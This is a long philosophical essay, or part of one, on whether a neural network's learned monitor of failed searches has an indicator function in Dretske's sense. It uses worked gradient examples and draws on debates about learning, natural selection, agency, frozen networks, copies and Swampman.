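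The formula contains c and r but not F, which affects the update only by determining r. We therefore cannot use the formula to work out which condition training recruited the monitor for. Suppose 95% of the failed searches concern obscure novels, and so do 5% of the successful ones. A unit that responds only to obscurity, and is active for about 94% of obscure novels and 6% of famous ones, will be active on 90% of failed searches and 10% of successful ones, just like c. Its read-out will therefore get the same update of 0.10. So will the read-out of any other unit with the same covariance with the reward, whatever condition it responds to.

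The obscurity unit correlates with obscurity, failed searches and penalties for answering, and each correlation is part of why it got its read-out. Condition three requires only that a correlation be part of the reason, so a single unit can pass the test for several conditions at once. It would fail for a condition that made no difference to the covariance, such as whether the power is on.

Hofmann and Schulte's objection about coincidences also applies here. Training estimates the gradient by averaging −p(1 − p)cr over a batch of questions. With 100 questions in a batch, a unit whose activity is independent of F will typically get a gradient of about 0.018 in one direction or the other by chance. Each step therefore moves the weight according to the coincidences in that batch, not the correlation in general. But chance coincidences tend to cancel over many batches, whereas the monitor's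 gradient stays near 0.10 at first because its activity depends on F. A correlation with a lasting source therefore explains most of the growth of w, as the reply to Hofmann and Schulte required.

### Recruiting a monitor and building one

So far c has been fixed, and training has changed only what the network does with it. But c depends on weights of its own, and training can change those as well. Suppose the monitor's activity can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and let a be one of its incoming weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for a is

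E[−p(1 − p)r × w × ∂c/∂a],

where ∂c/∂a is how fast the monitor's activity rises as a increases. Because w is one of the factors, the gradient for a is zero while w is zero. On the first step, training changes the read-out and leaves the monitor alone. Once w is positive, training also adjusts the incoming weights so as to raise c when the search has failed and lower it when the search has succeeded. A monitor that improves from 90% and 10% to 99% and 1% raises the best possible reward from 0.40 to 0.49.

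Engineers rely on this behaviour in ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide an image generator with a sketch or other image. It connects to the generator through layers whose weights start at zero. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that these layers still learn because the gradient for a weight depends on the activity coming into it, not on the weight's own value. In *UniControl* (2023), a related system, the parameters that act through such a layer get no gradient before the first update and start to learn after it.

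A simplified formula shows how the monitor and its read-out affect each other's training. Let D be the monitor's average activity when the search has failed minus its average activity when the search has succeeded, which is 0.8 in the example. While w is small and b is still 0, the expected reward is approximately Dw/8. The gradient for w is then D/8, and the gradient for D, if training could adjust it directly, would be w/8.

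If D is 0.8 and w is 0, the read-out grows first, and training recruits an existing indicator. If D is 0 and w starts at 0.8, as it might with random initial weights, the read-out initially stays the same while training makes the unit correlate with F, so training builds the monitor. If both are 0, neither changes, even though a monitor would be useful. Most training starts with small random weights throughout the network and changes all of them at once, so recruiting and building usually happen together.

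### Lazy and rich training

How much building happens depends on how far training changes the network's internal features, meaning the patterns its hidden units respond to. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to cases in which a network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights:

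f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for the input x, θ is the set of all its weights, θ₀ is their starting values, and ∇f is the gradient of the output. The gradient is taken at the starting weights, so training can only change how existing features are combined. This happens when the network's output is multiplied by a large number, because a tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the data and the hidden units barely change.

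Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a network with three hidden units. With an output multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the incoming weights of the 200 units hardly moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, those weights grew and lined up with the three units of the other network, which is called rich training.

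In lazy training, a monitor correlates with F about as well at the end as it did at the start, so any influence it gains must come from a correlation that was already there, as in the rat example. That influence may not depend on a single identifiable read-out, because tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. Rich training can also create a monitor that didn't exist at the start. The division into lazy and rich training is a simplification, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning takes more forms than this division allows.

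Training from random weights probably has to be rich to work well. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. Fine-tuning differs because it starts from a network that already has useful features. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning on 14 language tasks was often close to lazy when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), regularisation, which limits how training changes the model, can also keep fine-tuning close to its linear approximation.

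Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems seems even lazier. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared fine-tuned models with their linear approximations using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on worked examples. The internal features of the reinforcement-learning models had also changed much less. The large divergences for the models fine-tuned on worked examples don't fit easily with Malladi and colleagues' result for ordinary fine-tuning. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Malladi and colleagues focused on tasks with little data, sometimes only a couple of dozen examples. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the linear approximation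 began to break down when they prolonged reinforcement learning on hard problems.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied which features changed as a small language model was trained in mathematics with reinforcement learning. They applied the same sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into interpretable features, to the model at 13 points during training. Most of the change was in about ten features near the output, and the ones that grew stronger mainly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps. Adding those features to the original model's activity raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5% to 19%, about the same as the 17.5% that training achieved. So most of the early gain came from using features the model already had. After another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct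 answers in any format also rose, from 30% to 41%.

This evidence suggests that a short period of reinforcement learning is more likely to use a monitor left by pretraining than to build a new one. However, the evidence is about mathematics and layout, not monitors. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also complicates the conclusion slightly. It found that fine-tuning on examples quickly adds many new features and discards many old ones, while reinforcement learning works more slowly but keeps changing which features matter most.

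Fine-tuning can also do some of both. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) mathematically analysed a very simple two-layer network. Depending on the sizes of the initial weights in the two layers, fine-tuning can reuse pretrained features almost unchanged, learn new ones regardless of pretraining, do neither, or reuse the old features while refining them. A monitor formed in the last of these ways would be partly recruited and partly built. The paper also proves that a network cannot maximise both its reliance on old features and its capacity to learn new ones.

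### Is a built monitor recruited because it indicates?

The recruitment test requires the learning to happen partly because of the correlation, but the correlation can begin before or during training. Unlike Dretske's rat, which already has a state that indicates the light before its training starts, a built monitor indicates nothing at first. It can still meet the test, even though there is initially nothing to recruit in the ordinary sense of the word.

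When D starts at 0 and w at 0.8, with a step size of 1, the first step raises D to about 0.1 and leaves w unchanged. On the second step w has a positive gradient, because the unit now correlates with F. From then on, the correlation and the read-out each make the other grow. This is not circular in the way Baker complained about, because each change depends on earlier values. Most of the growth of w meets the third condition, even though its initial value of 0.8 was an accident.

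Animals may work in much the same way. In Engel and colleagues' simulation, a network reached about 80% accuracy within several thousand trials by learning to read out neurons that were already tuned to directions of motion. Their tuning changed much more slowly. After 65,000 trials, about as much training as monkeys had received on the same task, the category influenced the responses of roughly 16% of them. By 420,000 trials, the neurons had split into two groups, each responding to one category. Recordings from the monkeys resembled the earlier stage. Of 156 neurons in the relevant area, 18% were tuned to both direction and category, and about 4% to category alone. If being built by training disqualified a state from having a learned function, many states in trained animals could be disqualified too.

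A harder case is one where the engineers freeze w at 0.8 and train only the monitor's incoming weights. The unit then comes to correlate with F because its activity already makes the network abstain. This fails the third condition, because the correlation cannot explain a connection that existed before it. Yet the argument that the unit has a function seems at least as strong as before. The unit tracks failed searches because tracking them makes the network abstain at the right times, and Wright's formula requires this kind of explanation.

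One could therefore widen the test so that a state acquires an indicator function if training establishes either its read-out or its correlation because the two together improve the output. This keeps the idea that functions come from learning, but it gives up part of Dretske's account of behaviour. Even Baker and Ludwig allowed that the correlation explains why C causes pressing. But when the read-out is frozen, the correlation explains when the unit is active and not why its activity leads to abstaining. Dretske might reasonably call this a different kind of function. Ordinary training adjusts both sets of weights, so it doesn't require a choice between the original test and the wider one.

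### Is a loss a reward?

The rat is rewarded with food, whereas most networks are trained to reduce a loss. In one sense the difference is trivial, because reducing a loss is the same as raising its negative, and in the example both methods gave an update of 0.10. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) defines a squared-error loss that compares features of the text a model writes with features of a reference text, then rewrites the gradient of that loss as an update from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a suitable reward. The same training step can therefore be described as reducing a loss or as raising a reward.

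The feedback can still differ, because a reward evaluates only what the network did, while a label gives the right output whatever the network did. In the example, the network learns nothing from the questions on which it abstains, because it earns 0 whether or not its search had failed. If it came to abstain on every question, it would stop learning, whereas training with labels could still correct it.

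The developers would also have to know when the network's search had failed before they could set y to 1 under F, whereas they can give the reward just by checking its answers. Labels written without reference to the network will usually depend on something else, such as how obscure the question seems to a person.

Neither difference affects the third condition, which concerns only learning and a correlation. If food matters to the rat in a way that a loss doesn't matter to a network, then on Dretske's theory this would bear on whether the network has desires, since he explains desires through what reinforces behaviour, but not on whether the correlation explains the read-out.

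### AlexNet, DQN and goals

Butlin reaches a similar conclusion about two systems. One is AlexNet (2012), which assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. For each training image, gradient descent adjusts the weights based on the difference between the network's output and the correct label. After some training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and makes the output "panda" more probable. Because the pattern correlates with pandas, training preserves the weights through which it has this effect. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions.

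So does DQN (2015), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. No one tells DQN the right move. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects each estimate by a fraction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and each correction is half the error. A move that scores 10 points gets an estimate of 5. The next time DQN makes the earlier move that leads to that position, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the earlier move gets an estimate of 2.25 even though it scored nothing itself. In this way DQN can learn to make a move because of what it makes possible later.

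AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin thinks this is why it seems wrong to call AlexNet an agent, and concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak as an account of agency. Butlin adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and rewards. Systems that learn in this way have goals. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that those that also search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

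Something can have a function without being an agent, as the heart does. On Butlin's account, if learning keeps a feature of a system because of what the feature does, then doing that is its function. AlexNet's panda pattern could have a function in this sense. But AlexNet had to learn its features from labelled pictures, so here too training largely created the correlation between the pattern and pandas. Butlin's claim that the third condition holds therefore depends on counting correlations that arise during training.

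Training by reward is not enough for goals either. Butlin excludes systems that solve bandit problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards, where no choice affects the situations that follow. The network that answers or abstains is in this position, because its answer to one question doesn't affect the next question. So its monitor can have a function even though the network as a whole has no goals. Butlin would also deny that a network trained with labels to copy DQN's moves has goals, even though it might play just as well, because its own training took no account of the moves' later effects. Some readers will find it odd that two systems with the same behaviour can differ in whether they have goals. Dretske's theory has the same kind of consequence for functions, because it also depends on a system's history.

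### Next-word prediction

Pretraining a language model is much more like training AlexNet than training DQN, because the training text supplies the correct next word and the model's prediction doesn't affect the text that follows. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training has no goals, even though people later use it to generate long passages, where each word it produces becomes part of its input. Reinforcement learning after pretraining could give it goals.

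A monitor can still get a read-out from next-word prediction, but its activation, c, must correlate with the model's prediction error. Let q be the probability the model gives to some word, and let y be 1 if that word comes next and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss, gradient descent changes the weight from c to that word's score in proportion to E[(y − q)c]. The weight grows if, when the monitor is active, the word comes next more often than the model predicted.

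Suppose the text reads "The author of this novel is". The next word is the author's name, whether or not the model's search for it has succeeded. A failed search doesn't make "I don't know" any more likely to come next, so this text doesn't train the model to connect a monitor of failed searches to those words. But the monitor could still reduce the loss by making the model less confident. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible names, and after a failed search the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong one and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The right name then gets about 0.0001, and the loss is 9.2. If the monitor's activity instead evened out the probabilities, the right name would get 0.001 and the loss would fall to 6.9. Pretraining could therefore build such a monitor, or use an existing one, to lower the model's confidence without connecting the monitor to an admission of ignorance.

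Fine-tuning on examples could connect a monitor for failed searches to the reply "I don't know" if people had written that reply after questions about obscure novels, since the model's searches often fail on those. But a unit that tracked obscurity directly would fit such examples better, so training would strengthen its read-out faster. Reinforcement learning that penalises the model's own wrong answers ties the feedback much more closely to search failure, because whether an answer is wrong depends on whether that model's search has failed.

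## How does learning differ from natural selection, and which does training resemble?

Natural selection can also connect an indicator to a movement. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, retells a story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski about simple creatures called kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt at dawn. A mutation lets one kimu detect red things and inclines it to approach them. At dawn it climbs a hill to see the red sunrise and escapes the snorf, which are bad at climbing. It leaves more young, and the mutation spreads over the generations. The kimu now have an internal state that correlates with red things and makes them approach, and this wiring spread partly because of the correlation. Dretske still denies that what the state indicates explains any individual kimu's behavior.

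### Dretske's reason for the contrast

Suppose a kimu, K, is born after the mutation has spread. K's state makes it approach red things because K grew from genes that have this effect. K would be wired the same way even if no snorf had ever come near it. Selection explains why the population contains kimu with this wiring rather than some other, because kimu without it tended to die. Learning, by contrast, changes the wiring of the animal whose behaviour we want to explain. The rat in the Skinner box did not respond to the light before its training, and it does now partly because of what its own brain state indicated.

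Dretske says much the same about the scarlet gilia, a plant that changes colour in summer. The botanists who studied it wrote that it does this "in order to" attract pollinators. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) quotes Dretske's objection that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted pollinators. Attracting them presumably made a difference to the plant's ancestors, but not to how this plant developed. An engineer supplied the thermostat's wiring, so the thermostat did not learn it either.

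Dretske's contrast between learning and natural selection is about explaining behaviour. Bauer notes that Dretske accepts natural functions when discussing representation. The gilia's internal state could therefore have the evolved function of indicating the season, even though the plant has no thoughts that explain its change of colour.

### Does selection explain an individual's traits?

Elliott Sober gave the best-known argument for Dretske's side in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why all the children in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. To explain that, we would have to mention Sam's lessons. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states Sober's thesis precisely: selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its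 traits rather than different ones.

Karen Neander replied that this overlooks how selection builds up adaptations over many generations. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* explains her reply with an imaginary species in which every organism has one parent and a single copy of each gene. The sequence A2, B2, C2 has evolved from A1, B1, C1 through successive mutations. To add some numbers, suppose the population stays at 1,000 and one birth in 1,000 brings the mutation from B1 to B2. If only one organism in each generation carries A2, the combination of A2 and B2 arises about once in 1,000 generations, but once selection has spread A2 to the whole population, it arises about once every generation. Selection for A2 therefore makes organisms with both genes far more likely to be born, and Neander concludes that it is a cause of the traits of the individuals born later.

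Sober's defenders can accept the arithmetic. Suppose O is one of the organisms with both genes. It inherited A2 from its parent and got B2 from a mutation. Without the earlier selection, O would probably not have existed, which is different from existing with A1. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether O could have had different genes or a different parent. Philosophers broadly agree that Sober's side needs a theory of when an individual in an imagined situation is the same individual as an actual one. In *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, Helgeson argues that Neander's side needs such a theory too.

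Learning does not raise this difficulty. We know the trained rat could have existed with different wiring, because it did a few weeks earlier. The same is true of a network whose read-out weight was 0 when training began and is 4 now. Dretske's contrast therefore holds for learning whoever is right about selection. If Neander is right, the contrast is less sharp than Dretske thought, because the states of K's ancestors, though not states of K itself, would help to explain why K approaches red things.

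### Dennett's objection

Suppose two networks have the same weights. Training produced the read-out in one, while an engineer set it by hand to the same value in the other after seeing that the monitor tracked failed searches. Both networks abstain on the same questions. Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, challenged Dretske with cases of this general kind. According to Butlin, the objection is that evolution or design could establish the same relationship between conditions, internal states and behaviour, so it is unclear why only learning should count.

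One reply is that without a learning requirement, thermostats and scarlet gilias would be agents, which seems wrong. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it only restates the verdict that Dennett wants Dretske to justify. A better reply uses the definition of autonomy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. A system is autonomous to the extent that its behavior is independent of its designers' knowledge, or more generally of the information that went into its initial form. The engineer had to know what the monitor tracks before typing in the weight, but training did not require anyone to know this. Similarly, the gilia's response to the season was in its genes from the start, whereas the rat's response to the light was not.

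But autonomy is a matter of degree. The rat was born with eyes and a liking for food, and a network starts with a layout that engineers chose. Butlin accepts that a full defence of the learning requirement would need more than this. Dennett's objection, however, challenges a claim about agency and thought, and an indicator function requires neither. Dretske can agree that learning, selection and design all produce indicator functions, but with different origins.

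### One source of functions or several?

Ruth Millikan traces learned functions back to evolution. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, she describes identical twins, one who plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, and one who plays the clarinet and has a callus on the right thumb. The calluses have different functions, because one set protects the fingertips and the other protects the thumb, yet they come from the same genes and the same history of selection. Described more generally, each callus has the function calluses have always had, which is to protect whatever lies under it. Millikan thinks learning works the same way. Selection favoured animals whose brains could form useful connections, and a new connection in one animal's brain gets its function from that general ability, even if no ancestor had the same connection.

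On this view, the function of the rat's state C depends on the evolution of conditioning. A network's monitor has no such evolutionary history. The nearest equivalent is the function of the training procedure, so the monitor's function would depend on what engineers designed that procedure to do.

Papineau's definition of function is harder to apply to learning. A trait has the function of producing an effect if it is present now because selection favoured ancestral versions of it for producing that effect. Taken literally, this excludes most of what people learn, since few beliefs have ancestral versions. In earlier work Papineau proposed that learning is itself a kind of selection, an idea with a long history in psychology. *Without Miracles* describes B. F. Skinner's argument that the environment selects behaviour during an animal's life much as it selects inherited traits over generations,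 and that neither process needs purposes. *What Darwin Got Wrong* uses the same similarity against Darwin, asking why people still believe his theory when nobody believes Skinner's any more. But Skinner's theory could fail because animals also learn in other ways, which would be no reason to doubt natural selection.

In *Learning and Selection* (2008), Justine Kingsbury examines Papineau's proposal using a general account of selection by David Hull and colleagues. On this account, selection requires repeated cycles of copying and variation in which interaction with the environment affects what gets copied. Kingsbury concludes that some learning fits this account but much of it does not. For example, someone who hears that a shop closes at five may simply believe it, without trying out several beliefs and keeping the one that worked. So if functions require selection, we cannot assume that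 everything learned has a function.

Justin Garson avoids part of this problem by not requiring copying. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), a trait's function is an activity that led to the trait being reproduced, or merely retained, better than other members of a population. A synapse could therefore have a function if it outlasts competing synapses because of what it does. Garson requires that members of the population affect one another's chances of being reproduced or retained. Without this requirement, the theory would cover too much. For example, it would imply that hardness is a function of hard rocks on a beach because they last longer than soft ones.

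Nicholas Shea does not require selection. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) lists three processes that can give something a function by making it persist because of its effects: natural selection, contributing to an organism's own survival, and learning from feedback. Butlin explains that persisting because of its effects is not enough to give something a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it is one way nature produces complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes, often by using representations.

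Butlin extends this to machine learning, where training also builds up complicated abilities step by step and lets a system achieve the same result in varied conditions. This similarity is a better basis for attributing learned functions to networks than the claim that all learning is selection, which Kingsbury's argument puts in doubt. It still requires judging which processes are enough like natural selection, and someone who defines functions by their evolutionary history will not accept it.

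### Where training belongs

Butlin maps natural selection onto learning. A population corresponds to a single learning system, and traits that become more or less common correspond to dispositions or combinations of weights that the system keeps or changes. The environment a new generation faces corresponds to an input, and that generation's traits correspond to whatever in the system determines its output. In both processes, feedback from the environment determines what persists.

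So a network in training corresponds to a whole species rather than a single organism. This helps Dretske, who objected that selection changes a population without explaining how each member is wired. In training, the network that changes is also the one whose behaviour we want to explain.

Evolutionary algorithms are an alternative to gradient descent for training networks. A program creates many networks, scores them, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the rest. The table compares both methods with natural selection and the rat's conditioning.

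| Process | What changes | Where new variants come from | What the feedback responds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | The make-up of a population | Mutation, without regard to usefulness | Survival and number of offspring |
| Evolutionary algorithm | The make-up of a set of networks | Random changes to copied weights | The total score of each network |
| Conditioning | One animal's brain | The animal's own varied behaviour | The result of each press |
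| Gradient descent | One network's weights | A calculation from the loss or reward | Errors or rewards on each batch of outputs |

The monitor for failed searches can illustrate the difference. Its read-out weight is w, and the network's expected reward is 0.40 × (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of abstaining when the monitor is active and inactive. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm starts with 300 networks that differ only in w, which is −0.5 in a third of them, 0 in another third and 0.5 in the rest. With p₀ at 0.5, their expected rewards are about −0.049, 0 and 0.049. The algorithm keeps the 100 best, which have a w of 0.5, and makes three copies of each, lowering w by 0.5 in one, leaving it unchanged in another and raising it by 0.5 in the third. The best of the new networks have a w of 1 and an expected reward of about 0.092.

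In two rounds the best networks' read-out has gone from 0.5 to 1, yet w never changed in any network while that network existed. The immediate reason a particular network has a w of 1 is that it is a copy of a network with a w of 0.5, and a random change added another 0.5. Sober and Neander disagree about this kind of case. A monitor in such a network would have an evolved function. Under gradient descent, by contrast, one network's w rises from 0 because of how its own monitor's activity covaried with the reward, as the earlier calculation showed.

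The two methods also assign credit differently. Suppose one of the 300 networks has both a good read-out for its monitor and a useless unit that strongly affects some rare output. The program will copy both, and only later variation and scoring could separate them. Gradient descent computes a separate derivative for every weight, so the useless unit does not gain influence merely by being in the same network as a useful one.

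The difference between blind mutation and directed gradient descent matters less. Evolution strategies try random changes to a single network's weights, then move the network towards the changes that scored well. Suppose such a method tries w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 on the monitor's read-out. The expected rewards are about 0.010 and −0.010, so the slope is 0.020/0.2 = 0.10, the same number the gradient formula gave. Blind trials and direct calculation can therefore produce the same change in the same network for the same reason. Dretske's account requires the correlation to explain the change, and it does so in both cases.

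Gradient descent does not fit Hull's account of selection, because it copies nothing and does not have to try out alternatives. Garson's theory fits better, at least in part. Read-outs affect one another's chances, because once one monitor has removed most of the error, little is left to strengthen another. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay of 0.1% per step, a read-out that the gradient did nothing to maintain would fall to less than 1% of its original size after 5,000 steps. A read-out therefore lasts through such training because it keeps reducing the loss. But the comparison is loose, because training mostly adjusts the strengths of connections rather than keeping some and eliminating others.

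Developers may also select among networks in the ordinary sense, by training several versions and releasing the one that does best on their tests. As in Sober's classroom example, if only one version has a useful monitor, the tests may explain why that version was released, but its training explains why it has the monitor.

Ordinary training therefore resembles learning in what matters most for Dretske's contrast: one network changes, and the feedback on its own outputs explains how.

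### Networks that no longer learn

Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they release it. A network frozen this way keeps abstaining when its monitor is active, even if abstaining no longer helps. In this respect it resembles the scarlet gilia, which would change colour even if no pollinators came. By contrast, a rat would eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer brought food.

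Butlin considers two views of whether frozen systems are agents. On one, agents are systems that can learn in the right way, so a network is an agent before training has taught it anything and stops being one when its developers freeze it. On the other, agents are systems whose outputs result from the right kind of learning, so a network becomes an agent gradually and remains one after it is frozen. Butlin prefers the second view, partly because it lets a system's history set the standards for its current behaviour. It also matches how we treat people, since we still attribute earlier beliefs to someone who can no longer form new memories.

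The same reasoning applies to functions, which don't require agency. The frozen network differs from the gilia because success once shaped its own wiring. Suppose that after the network's release, people start phrasing questions in a way that activates the monitor even when the search succeeds. The monitor becomes less reliable, and no further training corrects it. It is more natural to say that the monitor now fails more often at the job training gave it, just as an old fuel gauge may fail after its maker has closed. If freezing had removed the monitor's function, these false activations would not be mistakes.

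### Copies and Swampman

A company may run thousands of copies of a trained network, most of which never went through training themselves. This is a problem for Butlin's claims about agency, which concern particular implementations of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Read strictly, the claims would apply only to the implementation that did the learning. A copy that produces the same answers through the same internal processes would then not be an agent, and by parallel reasoning its monitor might have no learned function.

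Swampman, a famous example in philosophy, is exactly like a trained system but has no history. In Donald Davidson's story (1987), he is a perfect physical double of a living person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) describes the disagreement over whether his internal states are about anything. Those who think they are point out that he moves, speaks and reacts just like the original, while those who base content on history say that nothing in him has a function yet. Lalor gives the example of a double that appears while its original is having a heart attack. On the historical view, the original's heart is malfunctioning because selection favoured hearts that pump blood, but the double's heart can't malfunction because it has no function yet.

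Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander deny that Swampman could learn in the proper sense, because he has no evolved abilities to start from. Butlin makes the weaker claim that Swampman would not be an agent immediately. Lalor defends a position between these two and the view that Swampman has thoughts from the start. If Swampman appears next to a fly and begins to wave it away, the fly's movements soon help keep his hand moving and his eyes following it. Lalor argues that the states guiding him are then about the fly, because his contact with it helps explain why those states continue.

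If training had produced different weights, a copied network would have had those weights instead. This makes it unlike Swampman, who resembles a person by accident and would have been the same if that person had lived differently. A copy's monitor makes it abstain partly because the original network's monitor correlated with failed searches during training, and copying preserves the result. A network with the same weights generated at random would be a true swamp network, and its monitor would not yet have a function on Dretske's account.

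A copied network inherits its function in one sense, because it gets its wiring from an earlier network. But the function is not evolved unless someone also selected among different versions. Animals have no close equivalent, since a clone of the trained rat would not be born with the habit of pressing a lever in the light. The simplest description is that the original network learned the function and copying preserved it.

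The way developers train large networks supports this. They often spread the work over many machines, each holding a full copy of the weights. Each machine computes a gradient from its own share of the data, and then all the copies make the same update, based on the average gradient. With 1,000 machines, each processes only a thousandth of the data. If a copy could learn only from the data its own machine processed, it would be hard to say that any copy had learned what the network learned. It makes more sense to treat the shared weights as what learns and each running copy as an instance of them.

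Sober's question about identity also has a fairly simple answer here. A server that loads the finished weights would have loaded different ones if training had gone differently, so the training explains why the network on this server abstains rather than answering every question. If different weights made it a different network, then the original would also have become a different network at every step of its training, and no network could ever learn.

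### Learning within a conversation

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but what the user writes can still change how the chatbot responds. For example, a network might learn in training to abstain when its monitor is active, but only with users who have complained about guesses. A new user's complaint meets this condition, and the network starts to abstain. Training had already connected the monitor to abstaining under this condition, so the conversation did not recruit it.

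A user could invent a game in which the network must write "red" or "blue" before answering each question. After each answer, the user tells it that "blue" was right if the answer was wrong, and "red" if the answer was correct. Suppose that after 20 rounds the network writes "blue" whenever the monitor is active, and that it would have settled on "red" if the user had reversed the colours. Training never connected the monitor to either colour. The monitor's correlation with wrong answers during the game explains the new connection, so all three conditions of the recruitment test seem to hold, even though no weight has changed. The connection depends on activations from the earlier rounds and disappears when the conversation ends.

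The network can acquire a new function even though it relies on a general ability to follow patterns, which it got from training. The rat also relies on a general ability, which it got from evolution. Millikan's example of callouses likewise shows that a fixed plan can produce parts with new functions when the surroundings differ. It seems best to say that the monitor acquires a learned function that lasts as long as the conversation. Someone who takes "wiring" to mean lasting connections will disagree, although Butlin's three conditions don't require the change to last.

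### Does the end of training rescue the learning period?

Before he used functions to explain misrepresentation, Dretske tried to explain it with a learning period. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he proposed that a state gets its content during this period, when a teacher or the environment ensures that the state occurs only with the right condition. Afterwards, other things may set off the state, and then it misrepresents. For example, a child might learn a concept of robins from clear examples and later mistakenly apply it to another bird.

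Jerry Fodor attacked this proposal in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). He thought the line between the learning period and the rest of life was unprincipled, because a learner's use of a symbol doesn't suddenly change from practice to serious use. He also objected that the proposal ignores what would have happened if the other bird had appeared during the learning period. The bird would have set off the child's state too, so even during the lessons the state was correlated with robins or birds that look like them, and applying it to the other bird later was not a mistake.

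The first objection is much weaker for neural networks. Their weights stop changing after a certain training step, which the developers can usually identify exactly. The choice of step may depend only on their budget, but the difference between a network that is still changing and one that has stopped is real. The distinction is less clear when pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow one another, or when developers resume training after a release.

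Fodor's other objection applies to networks directly. Suppose a monitor was active during training only when a search had failed, but no training question was in Welsh. After release, a Welsh question activates the monitor even though the search succeeds. Researchers could give the same question to a version of the network saved during training. If the monitor is active there too, Fodor is right that a Welsh question would have activated it during training.

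Dretske could answer that training used a fixed collection of questions, so there was no chance of a Welsh one, much as there was no chance of a squirrel at his door. The gradient supports a slightly different answer. Only questions that the network actually received changed the read-out, so a Welsh question that never came up had no effect, however the monitor would have responded to it. The monitor's actual record with failed searches therefore explains the read-out. This answer works only for conditions absent from training. Obscure novels were present throughout, and their correlation with failed searches remains a problem.

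Dretske's later theory does not require a learning period without errors. The monitor in the worked example was active on 10% of successful searches throughout training, and its read-out still grew because the monitor's activity correlated with failure. The theory also does not require learning to end, since a read-out has a history at every stage. If developers resumed training and rewarded guesses after failed searches, the monitor's influence on abstaining would shrink or reverse, and the explanation of what it does would change from that point on.

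## Do the functions belong to the network or to its designers?

People arrange almost everything about a network's training, from the data to the loss, and decide what to use the finished network for. An engineer who connects a metal strip to a furnace makes the same kind of choices, and the strip has only a derived function. A sceptic could therefore accept that gradient descent strengthened a monitor's read-out because the monitor correlated with failed searches, and still say that the monitor's function comes from the developers. On this view, the developers wanted a network that outputs "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, and they used training to connect the monitor to that output, just as the engineer used wiring to connect the strip to the furnace.

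### Dretske on manufactured intelligence

In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) doubted that anyone could manufacture intelligence, because he thought that behaviour is intelligent only if the system's own thoughts help to explain it. A builder can install a state that carries information about the temperature and connect it to a switch, but then the builder's knowledge explains the connection. In *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, McNamara (1993) identifies Dretske's underlying assumption that a state can govern a system's behaviour because of its content only if the system acquired the state through the right kind of interaction with its environment. If that is correct, people can't supply such a state ready-made.

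Dretske drew the line elsewhere in an earlier paper, *Machines and the Mental*, where he held that people can respond to what symbols mean, while machines and animals respond only to the symbols themselves. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that a symbol's meaning isn't one of its causal properties for people either. The theory in *Explaining Behavior* avoids much of this objection. What C indicates explains why C came to control the lever, even though it doesn't push the rat's paw. This theory also puts a rat that learns on the same side of the line as a person. A network that learns seems to belong there too, whatever it is made of.

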